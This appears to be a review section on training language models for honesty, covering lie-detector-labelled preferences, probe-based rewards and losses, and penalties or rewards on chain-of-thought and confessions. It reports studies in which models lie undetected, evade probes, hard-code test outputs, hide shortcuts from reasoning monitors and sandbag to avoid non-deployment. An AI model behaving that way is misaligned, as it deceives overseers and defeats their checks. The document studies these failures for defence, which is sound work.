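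The reference model's honesty matters too. For 14 groups of runs, *Scaling Trends* reports regressions that predicted the final policy's rate of undetected lies from the reference model's own rate and from how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies over honest answers. In 12 of the groups, the sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. The analysis is correlational, but it gives developers a reason to measure the reference model's honesty first.

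### Why DPO was safer

In *Avoiding AI Deception*, DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time when the lie detector had a realistic true positive rate. Across all the detectors in the experiment, they lied at most 65% of the time and, on average, half as often as GRPO policies.

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, since only a GRPO policy gets feedback on which of its own lies succeed. A DPO policy is trained on a single pair for each prompt, so it's hard to tell whether a lie won because of its wording or because of something in the prompt. The policy can still learn how often labellers prefer lies overall.

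The figures fit this account. At a TPR of 82%, lies win about 23% of comparisons under the labelling formula, and the DPO policy lied in 15% of its answers. At a TPR of 57%, lies win about 38% of comparisons, but the GRPO policy lied in 93% of its answers, far more often than we would expect from the labels alone. Changing the KL coefficient did not significantly affect DPO. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, DPO policies lied less than 10% of the time at every coefficient tested.

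With a strong detector, GRPO and DPO led to similar rates of lying, so GRPO's extra exploration brought no clear gain in honesty. Exploration usually improves other qualities, and Cundy and Gleave cite comparisons in which methods that sample from the policy consistently do better. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so we can't tell from the experiment how much quality a developer would give up by choosing DPO.

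### Catching evasive lies with a lower threshold

The detector could still partly distinguish the evasive policies' lies from truthful answers. Nearly all the answers from the GRPO policy trained with the 57% detector scored below the training threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would catch many of these lies but also cause more false alarms.

A lower threshold would work less well on the DPO policy in the table. Its answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so the detector would flag many honest answers.

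The detector used the original model's activations on these answers, not the trained policy's. In the follow-up, the researchers also trained a detector on the policy's own activations, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The measured rates of undetected lying stayed the same within the margin of error.

In a small test, the researchers rewrote one deceptive answer in several ways. The detector still scored it above 0.999 in Russian or verse, so it was responding to more than the original wording. But when they wrote a lie by hand in the style of the dataset's truthful answers, the score dropped to 0.07.

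### When the detector saves money

The obvious alternative to SOLiD is to have costly labellers check a random share *s* of all answers. A lie then gets an average reward of 2 − 3*s*, compared with 1 for a truthful answer, so the labellers have to check more than a third of the answers to discourage lying.

In a rounded version of the main experiment, half of 120,000 answers are lies, and the detector catches 80% of them while flagging 1% of truthful answers. Training the detector takes about 6,000 costly reviews, and checking the flagged answers takes another 48,600. The total of 54,600 reviews is 45.5% of the dataset, so checking the same number of answers at random would also remove the incentive to lie.

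The detector has a clear advantage when lies are rarer. Suppose only 10% of the answers are lies, and the developer trains a cheaper detector on 300 of them, which catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truthful answers. The whole procedure then takes 18,000 costly reviews:

- 3,000 to find 300 lies for training the detector
- 9,600 for lies that the detector catches
- 5,400 for truthful answers that it wrongly flags

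If 18,000 reviews were assigned at random, they would cover 15% of the answers, and a lie would receive an average reward of 1.55, more than a truthful answer would. (The paper reports 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.) With SOLiD, the average reward for a lie would be −0.4.

This comparison assumes that the policy doesn't learn to evade the detector. It therefore leaves out an advantage of random checks, which is that the policy can't make them less likely by changing how it lies. A developer could combine the two methods by also sending some randomly chosen unflagged answers to the costly labellers.

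A variant called SOLiD-Defer skips the review of flagged answers and gives them all a reward of −1. In the first example, this eliminates all 48,600 of the later reviews, but it punishes truthful answers that the detector wrongly flags. In the original experiments, one policy trained this way at a TPR of 95% lied much more often, and the researchers suggested that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector.

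The follow-up didn't reproduce this. SOLiD-Defer did about as well as ordinary SOLiD, even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers. The researchers think the clearest honest answers may still have received higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Larger models

Larger models could make SOLiD safer because their activations separate lies from truths better. AUROC rose from 0.981 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. But larger models could also make SOLiD more dangerous, because a larger reward model should need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

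*Scaling Trends* tests this on Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The researchers adjusted the KL coefficient during training to keep every policy about equally far from its reference model. At a TPR of 99%, the share of Llama answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest, though the largest was trained only once.

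The larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly at TPRs up to 80%, as the researchers had feared. The policies still lied less, apparently because the larger reference models were more honest to begin with. Deception also changed more gradually with the TPR than in the first paper, which is another reason not to treat 70% as a fixed boundary.

### The recommendations and their limits

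Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90% on relevant data, a method such as DPO that doesn't explore, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and a separate monitor to check for evasion. These recommendations fit their results, but some will be hard to follow in practice.

A detector's TPR depends on the lies used to measure it. Both papers trained their policies only on DolusChat, and Cundy and Gleave expect policies to become honest at a different TPR on other data. The follow-up team also tested detectors on lies that models told without being instructed to deceive. The detectors caught only 9% of the lies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. Still, a TPR above 90% on instructed lies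 isn't enough to meet the recommendation.

The other drawback of a high TPR is more false alarms. The follow-up team trained Qwen detectors on the MASK benchmark and used them on DolusChat, where catching 90% of lies meant flagging over 30% of truthful answers. In ordinary SOLiD, each of those flagged answers needs a costly review.

A strong KL penalty may also be hard to keep. Cundy and Gleave point out that current training of reasoning models uses ever smaller coefficients, and their policies told mostly undetected lies when the coefficient was low and the detector was mediocre. The follow-up gives some reason for optimism, because it allowed a divergence of 0.15 from the reference model, more than the 0.075 reported for the final run of Olmo 3, an open model. But more aggressive training could diverge much further. The starting models had also already been trained for honesty, and the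 results may differ for a model that hasn't.

The simulated labellers are probably the least realistic part of the experiments. Their choices depended only on whether an answer was truthful and whether the detector had flagged it. Real labellers catch some lies without a detector, judge answers on quality as well as honesty, and often compare two honest answers or two dishonest ones. If a cheap labeller preferred lies less strongly, the model would have less incentive to evade the detector. But labellers who also reward quality could favour a lie that makes a failed task look finished.

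DolusChat's definition of a lie also limits the results. The prompt always contains the relevant facts, so the model never needs outside knowledge to answer honestly. The experiments therefore don't show whether SOLiD makes a model more accurate about the world, or whether it works on lies about information that only the model has.

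## Using probes as a reward or a loss

A developer can use a lie detector only to label preference data before the policy is trained, or can use a probe to score the policy's answers throughout training. Probes are small, so scoring answers with one costs far less than checking each claim on the web. However, the policy may learn to change its activations to evade the probe while continuing to lie.

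### What each design lets the policy change

The developer first has to choose which model's activations the probe reads. One option is to run the policy's answer through a frozen copy of the base model and probe the copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so the policy can improve it only by writing something different. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe reward to train a model that writes practice tasks, gives this as the reason for its frozen copy.

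The alternative is to run the probe on the policy's own activations. This avoids running a second model, and it might detect something the policy learned during training, such as a new motive, that the base model wouldn't represent. But the score then depends on the policy's parameters as well as its text, so the same false sentence can get a better score after an update.

The score can enter training as a reward or as a loss. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes the answer *y*, and let s(y) be the probe's score for it. If the probe reads the policy, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

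average of [s(y) × ∇ log π(y)] + average of [∇s(y)]

The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The term with log π(y) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The term with ∇s(y) raises the score of answers the policy already writes by changing their activations.

Reinforcement learning uses only the log π part. It compares answers that all come from the same parameters, so a shift in activations that improves every score equally gives no answer an advantage. A probe loss uses the ∇s part. Training backpropagates from the score through the activations to the parameters, and adjusts them so that the same text would score better. This may also change the policy's behaviour, because activations influence the words that follow, but it doesn't have to. When the probe reads a frozen copy, ∇s(y) is zero, so the probe loss doesn't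 change the policy's parameters.

The developer must also decide whether to keep the probe frozen or refit it as the policy changes. Suppose a frozen linear probe gives lies an average score of +2 and truthful answers −2, and the loss is max(0, 1 + score). Lies then have a loss of 3 and truthful answers 0. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 3, lies score −1, truthful answers score −5, and the loss is 0 for both, even though the policy lies as often as before. The probe's AUROC is unchanged because every score dropped by the same amount, but its original threshold no longer separates lies from truthful answers.

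Refitting the probe on the new activations moves the threshold back between the two groups, so the policy gains nothing from the shift. It now has to write answers whose activations resemble those of truthful ones. It could also start to represent lies and truths the same way, and refitting the probe would not undo that.

| Design | How the policy can improve its score |
|---|---|
| Reward, read on the frozen base model | By writing different text, which may be more honest or may fool the probe |
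| Reward, read on the policy | By writing different text, including text that alters its own later activations |
| Loss, read on the policy, frozen probe | By moving its activations past a fixed threshold |
| Loss, read on the policy, refit probe | By moving its activations in ways that refitting doesn't reverse |

A frozen probe can become outdated even when the reward doesn't involve the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a coding reward, and a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, its score fell only to 0.792. The damage varies between tasks. The frozen probe that Bottman and Oblomkov used could still rank puzzles well, even after the model's honesty had collapsed.

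### Rewarding corrections with a frozen model

Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, read their reward on the frozen base model. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B, using questions that call for long factual answers. It works in four steps:

1. A localisation probe reads the answer token by token and marks each factual claim.
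2. A classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is a hallucination.
3. If that chance is above 70%, the policy gets a separate prompt about the claim. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
4. A reward probe grades the response. There is one such probe for retractions and another for corrections.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the training data for the probes. Only the probes in the last step provide a reward, so training does not directly reward the policy for hiding its hallucinations from the classification probe.

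The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, which the base model gives in text. Gibberish that scored well on the probe would therefore get a low reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers adjusted the rewards during training to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

After 360 updates, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes the probes running at test time, with 32 sampled responses to each flagged claim and the reward probes helping to pick the best. The reduction has three parts:

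| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy hallucinates less in its own answers | 10 |
| The rest of an answer improves once it contains corrections | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual hallucinations | 13 |

A user who ran the trained model by itself would get only the 10% reduction. Most of the 35 points come from putting corrections into the text, because the untrained model achieved a 24.9% reduction in the same way, according to a summary by Prasad and colleagues. With the corrections kept out of the text, the trained system's total reduction was 31%.

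The probes also missed 44% of the policy's hallucinations. Of the hallucinations they caught, the policy corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%, so it directly resolved about a third of all its hallucinations.

The policy's answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so its 10% didn't come from making fewer claims. Inserting corrections reduced the average to 59.1. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU.

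The main attraction is the cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 updates cost about $3,818, whereas using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, or 90 times as much. (The summary gives a lower figure, about $2,500 for all 360 updates.)

The same Gemini pipeline labelled the training data and counted the hallucinations in the final evaluation, which weakens its results. If Gemini tends to label a certain kind of false claim as true, the probes learn to do the same, training rewards the policy for making such claims, and the evaluation counts them as correct. The researchers audited the labels by hand, but a different fact-checker would give better evidence that the answers became more accurate.

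### Why the model needs a probe to use what it represents

A model's activations could be useful for training it, because the reward probes were better at judging corrections than Gemma was when asked directly. When the researchers picked the best of 256 corrections from the untrained model, choices based on the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

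Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not, on its own, use this information. It may not reliably distinguish requests for facts from requests for fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded confident guesses. The parts of the network that check a fact may also have little influence on the parts that write the answer. They haven't tested which explanation is right.

They also report that the reward probes worked equally well on the trained policy's activations and on the base model's, and conclude that changing behaviour is "far easier than changing representations". The experiment is a weak test of that claim, because the reward never depended on the policy's activations and so did not reward changing them. The result does show that the representations stayed stable enough over 360 such updates for the probes to keep working.

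### Training through the policy's own activations

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tried the more direct approach in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). At each step, the policy answered 16 prompts and the probes scored its activations. The loss was the same as in the example above, and its gradient passed through the activations into a small adapter. A KL penalty kept the policy's answers to ordinary instructions close to the base model's. The policy received no other reward for good answers.

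The researchers compared frozen and refit probes on harmful requests, using Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its tendency to refuse. The table shows how harmful the answers to 40 held-out requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training with a single linear probe.

| Model | Before training | Frozen probe | Refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
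| Llama 3 8B without refusals | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero, but most of the harmful behaviour remained. Harmful and harmless answers had both moved to the safe side of the probe's threshold, though a new probe could still tell them apart. Probes refit to track such changes ended up as much as 90 degrees from their original direction.

The models trained with refit probes became less harmful in unexpected ways. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, and a large share of Mistral's responses were broken text. A probe loss penalises certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like.

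The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to be honest, using refit probes for up to 30 steps. They trained the probes on examples in which a model lied because it was instructed to. The test used 100 of the MASK benchmark's pressure prompts.

| Training | Share of honest answers on MASK |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| One linear probe | 0.63 |
| A set of 16 non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| A set of 16 linear probes | 0.75 |

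With a set of 16 probes, an answer passes only if none of them flags it. After training, the model kept at least 95% of its average score on three tests of general ability, and its answers stayed coherent, unlike those in the harmfulness runs. In one test, the model played a public relations assistant for the Church of Scientology and had to say, in one word, whether members had targeted critics. The original model answered "No", contradicting what it said in a neutral conversation. The trained model answered "yes".

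These gains are probably overstated. The researchers evaluated the policy on the same prompts after every step and reported the checkpoint with the highest MASK score. With only 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so picking the best of up to 30 checkpoints favours lucky results. The rise to 0.63 is the least certain. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the rise to 0.70 or 0.75.

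More honest answers sometimes still contained errors. When a user asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a whistleblower and a secret congressional hearing. The trained model insisted that the animal was real, which counts as honest, but it also wrongly claimed that a museum had first mislabelled the skeleton as *Diplodocus*. Training with the probes had discouraged a lie about the main point but had not improved the model's knowledge of the details.

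The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models to check whether dishonesty was still detectable. On lies like those in the training data, AUROC was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. On answers to MASK, it was 0.69–0.72, compared with 0.73 before. Training therefore did little to make dishonesty harder to detect, but probes were not good at detecting lies on MASK even before training.

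It is unclear how long such changes last. Fine-tuning on 400 benign conversations undid the harmlessness training. One Llama model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama, with its usual safety training, stayed at about 0.12. The researchers didn't repeat this test for honesty.

### Why these results fit with RLFR

Frozen probes failed here but worked in RLFR, which also froze the model that the probes read. The policy's own activations didn't affect the reward in RLFR, so changing them couldn't raise it. In the harmfulness runs, only the probe was frozen, and the loss pushed the activations directly towards the safe side of the probe's threshold.

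RLFR and the frozen-probe runs can't be strictly compared, because they differ in two further ways. RLFR rewarded corrections of factual errors, whereas the frozen-probe runs were meant to remove harmful answers. RLFR also had separate ratings for legibility and relevance. The researchers in Zurich and Tübingen didn't report a frozen-probe run for honesty, so the same evasion is likely in such a run but not certain.

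### Penalties for cheating on code

An experiment on code falls between these two designs. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used a fixed probe that read the policy's own activations, but they used its score in a reward, with no gradient through the activations. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could cheat, for example by hard-coding the outputs that the visible tests expected. The reward was:

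1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0, minus λ × probe score

The probe score runs from 0 to 1, so a cheat that passes the tests and scores 1 on the probe earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure that scores 0 earns 0. For the penalty to make cheating worse than failing honestly, λ must be above 1. The results below come from training that included some problems with faulty tests, which only a cheat could pass.

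| λ | Reward for a detected cheat | Cheats among passing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% |

With λ at 10, honest solutions that also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 5.8% to 15.6% of attempts, so the policy solved more problems and cheated less. Across all settings with λ at 2 or 10, the probe penalty reduced cheating from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. A shorter check on Qwen3-14B gave a similar result.

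The researchers also tried a penalty based on word frequencies in the code. The policy learned to evade it, mostly by leaving out comments, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. A probe not used in that reward still flagged 96% of the cheats. The policy did not learn to evade a penalty based on structural features of the code together with literal inputs and outputs, so reading activations isn't the only way to avoid this problem.

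These results suggest that a fixed probe can keep working during training when it reads the policy's own activations, as long as no gradient passes through them. But the longest runs lasted 360 steps, and the prompt explicitly allowed cheating. Under a neutral prompt, the policy cheated in only 0.9% of attempts. Unlike many lies, cheating on tests also leaves evidence in the code.

### When the probe is the whole reward

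Keeping the gradient out of the activations doesn't prevent reward hacking through the text. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A linear probe applied at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the answer would be right.

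The students then used the probe's score as the only reward. They computed the score from a copy of the policy, which they updated to the latest checkpoint each round. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level for about the first 30 steps, so a short trial would have looked safe.

In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the policy learned to imitate the style of correct answers. Phrases such as "let me analyze this step by step" were more common in correct solutions, and the probe had apparently learned to rely on them. After training, 100% of responses had at least three such features, compared with 15% for a model trained on correct answers. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the policy produced a tidy solution that came to 84.

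Multiplying the probe's score by the score from an exact checker prevented the collapse. The checker gave 1 for a right answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer could not receive a reward above 0.1, whatever its style. Accuracy was 61.1%, not significantly better than the 58.3% from training on the checker alone. This method also requires a way to check answers, so it can't help with the open-ended questions where a probe would be most useful.

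The project used a very small model and one training run from each starting point, so it is weak evidence about larger models. It does clearly show that a probe can be excellent at sorting existing answers but useless as a training target. It also suggests that the result on code was better because the policy had to pass real tests to get any reward.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, also combined a probe with a reward for correct answers. They trained a system that plans a search query, selects passages and writes an answer. A small frozen network estimated the risk of hallucination from the strength of signals in the model's attention heads, and the reward was:

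α × overlap with the reference answer − λ × estimated risk

On Qwen3-8B, 21% of answers contained claims that the passages didn't support, compared with 32% for the best rival system. The reductions on two Llama models were smaller (5.6 and 3.3 percentage points). The risk estimate had an AUROC of only 0.76, and it was trained on true and false answers rather than supported and unsupported ones. A weak probe may still help if another reward provides most of the training signal. However, the comparison is with a different system, so the probe may not account for the whole improvement.

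### Comparing the studies

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two uses of the same kind of probe on Gemma-3-1B. When they used the probe to choose the preferred and rejected answers for DPO, the share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. Using the probe as a loss during training on toxic comments made little difference, with 35% of responses toxic, compared with 38% without it. They trained each method once and tested it on 100 prompts, so the second difference amounts to three responses.

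| Study | Activations read | Use of the score | Probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen base model | Reward, multiplied by text ratings | Frozen | 10% fewer hallucinations from the policy alone, 58% with the full system |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness | Policy | Loss | Frozen | Loss reached zero, most harmful behaviour remained |
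| The same study, honesty | Policy | Loss | Refit | MASK honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63–0.75 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Policy | Penalty beside a test reward | Frozen | Cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5% |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Recent copy of the policy | Whole reward | Frozen | Accuracy fell from 57% to 32% |
| Jia and colleagues | Answer generator | Penalty beside an answer reward | Frozen | Answers with unsupported claims: 21%, against 32% for a rival |

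The tasks in the table differ too much to allow a ranking of the designs. Still, the two clear failures have plausible causes that the more successful runs avoided. In one, a loss acted directly on the activations that a fixed probe took as input. In the other, the probe was the only source of reward for correct answers.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Many safety researchers object to using interpretability tools in training at all. Critics often call this "the most forbidden technique", a name from a 2025 essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

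Critics of training against probes mainly argue that an audit is informative only if the model hasn't been trained to pass it. Suppose a probe flags 30% of a policy's answers before training and 1% afterwards. The policy may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to lie without triggering the probe. If training had used only the text, the developer could look at the activations to find out. Once training also targets the activations, the developer needs another independent check, and there may not be one. A model that still lies but passes every test is more dangerous than one the developer can catch.

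Critics also worry that if the method appears to work, an AI company under commercial pressure might assume that its probes are still reliable unless somebody proves otherwise. Other experiments have shown that models can learn to evade probes, so critics think those who want to train with probes should have to show that the probes remain reliable.

Supporters reply that all training relies on imperfect signals. Rewarding answers that look honest can also teach a model to hide its lies, so leaving the activations alone doesn't make training safe. Activations might reveal things that text can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Other interpretability tools may also still detect lies in a model that evades one probe. Some supporters add that today's lie detectors are too unreliable to serve as a final audit, so training on them sacrifices less than critics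 suggest.

Avoiding probes in training doesn't necessarily keep them useful for audits. Wehner and Fritz also ran DPO with labels from an ordinary text classifier, and probes they fitted afterwards had an AUROC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 after DPO with labels from a single probe. This result comes from one run on one small model, but it is consistent with the frozen probe's loss of accuracy during ordinary training on code.

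Prasad and colleagues defend RLFR with the principle of "not fighting gradient descent". Training tends to find the easiest way to improve the score, so the developer should make honest behaviour easier than evasion. Running the probe on a frozen model helps because it removes the most direct form of evasion. The argument is convincing for invented details, which earn the policy no other reward in this set-up. It is weaker for a lie that earns another reward, such as a false report that a task is complete, because training can then reward the policy for keeping the lie and disguising it. The researchers accept that more training could eventually lead to evasion.

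Even people who support this research disagree about whether to refit the probe during training. Refitting worked much better than using a frozen probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, but it could do more harm in the long run. When a policy evades a frozen probe, a new probe can usually still detect the property. If the developer keeps refitting, only evasions that no probe of that type can detect will keep working, so training pushes the model to make the property unreadable to all such probes.

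The best available answer to this concern comes from new probes that the researchers fitted after training, which showed little loss over 30 to 50 steps. The one small warning sign was that a few of the later layers became harder to read in some harmfulness runs where the researchers replaced the probe with a completely new one after every step. The study does not show what would happen under stronger optimisation.

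A new probe also needs labelled examples of lies, and an auditor would most want to catch the lies the policy still tells after training. On MASK, where 25–37% of the trained models' answers were still not honest, new probes had an AUROC of about 0.7. That is too low to show that the remaining lies would be easy to find, although the AUROC was hardly higher before training. Critics worry most about models that have a reason to deceive their developers, and none of these models was known to have one.

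The two sides disagree more about later use than about experiments on small models. Some critics accept the research but don't want companies to apply it to their most capable models, where hidden dishonesty would do the most damage.

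## Rewards and penalties on a model's account of its own conduct

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when a model takes a shortcut, that reasoning often includes a description of it. The description may also appear in the answer or in a reply to a question about it. Such accounts are in plain language, so they're much easier to read than activations. In training, a developer can subtract reward when an account reveals a fault, or add reward when an account is accurate, whether or not it reveals a fault.

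### A payoff table for disclosure

Suppose a model can attempt a programming task honestly, which passes the tests 20% of the time, or hard-code the expected outputs, which always passes. Passing earns a reward of 1. A model that hard-codes the outputs can disclose or hide that it did so.

The figures in this example are invented. Under the penalty, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and cancels the reward whenever it spots a shortcut. It spots 95% of disclosed shortcuts and 30% of hidden ones. Under the separate reward, the model always keeps its point for passing, and a second grader gives 1 more point for a report it judges accurate. This grader accepts 90% of true reports and 50% of false ones.

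| What the model does | Task reward only | Penalty for a detected shortcut | Separate reward for an accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, truthful report | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.10 |
| Shortcut, disclosed | 1.00 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 | 1 + 0.90 = 1.90 |
| Shortcut, hidden | 1.00 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 |

With the penalty, hiding the shortcut yields the highest reward. The developer meant to punish the shortcut, but the monitor finds shortcuts mainly when the model discloses them, so in practice the penalty falls on disclosure. The separate reward makes disclosure the best-rewarded choice but leaves the shortcut as attractive as before, because an honest attempt and a disclosed shortcut both gain 0.90.

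Combining the two is risky. If the developer also penalizes the answer whenever the report admits a shortcut, disclosure earns more reward than concealment only while the penalty is below 0.40, the difference between 1.90 and 1.50.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out the general conditions in a mathematical model where training makes better-paid behaviour more common. Let d_o be the chance that the monitor detects open cheating and d_k the chance that it detects concealed cheating. Cheating costs the model *k*, and concealing it costs a further *c*. If detection cancels the whole reward, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating when:

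d_o − d_k > c

On a task with no honest solution, cheating of both kinds then disappears only if:

d_k > 1 − c − k

If *c* and *k* are both 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating. The penalty works better on tasks the model is likely to solve. In the table, a hidden shortcut yields a reward of 0.70, so an honest attempt yields more on average once its chance of passing is above 70%. Hochberg derived these conditions from theory and did not test them on language models.

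### Penalties on written reasoning

OpenAI reported in 2025 that a penalty on written reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions. As Hochberg recounts, the researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. Early in training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the monitor. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intention to do so. In Hochberg's model, such a delay occurs because concealed cheating is rare at first and takes time to spread.

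Google produced similar evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more detail, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

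- the frequency of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%
- features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking rose by 26%
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, though the model appears to have still mentioned most of its shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Most of the fall in hacking-related words would then have to come from briefer or vaguer mentions. A monitor that read the reasoning could still have found nearly two thirds of the shortcuts.

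In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model rewarded for passing tests may learn more shortcuts anyway.

Other companies have also exposed written reasoning to their graders by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critical account from 2026, reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. (CoT, or "chain of thought", is another name for the written reasoning.) One commenter discussing the incident argued that exposing the reasoning would have had no effect because it was irrelevant to the tasks involved, such as office work. Another replied that even on such tasks, a grader might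 well mark down a stated plan to cheat.

OpenAI had a similar problem with several models, and its checks found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion but points out that the checks could have missed a narrow effect. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader marked down only those samples. The model could learn to stop mentioning this wish while its score on a general test of readable reasoning stayed the same.

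Training a model on its answers can also affect how it reasons, even if graders never see the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks this effect could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried rewarding accurate reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. A system message asks for three things:

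1. a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each one
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and its score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and receives more for admitting it, as the last column of the payoff table shows.

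The grader judges whether the report is complete and supported by the evidence. This doesn't require certainty about whether the model broke a rule, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as to tests built to provoke misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested the trained model on several sets of tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed when it had misbehaved. The model would have left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

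*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, so it didn't teach the model to admit to faults it hadn't committed. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to name the requirement it had broken, while the untrained version more often said it was unsure.

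The reports got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline. The omission is important for lie detection, though, because the motive distinguishes a deliberate falsehood from a mistake.

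### When the answer's grader is easy to fool

The grader that scores a model's confessions can be fooled, just like the one that scores its answers. OpenAI tested this by training a model with the same weak judge scoring both. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter that alternated between 12-word and 18-word sentences. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the real length.

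The judge got worse at spotting broken word limits as the model learned such tricks. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. In its confession for the letter task, the model wrote that it had labelled the sentences with word counts, but that the first didn't appear to have 12 words.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. If an honest solution to a programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, the trick earns more reward on average. A false confession might also fool the confession grader half the time, but a model that confesses truthfully can point to the trick and show how it worked. If the confession grader accepts true confessions more than 50% of the time, they earn more reward on average than false ones.

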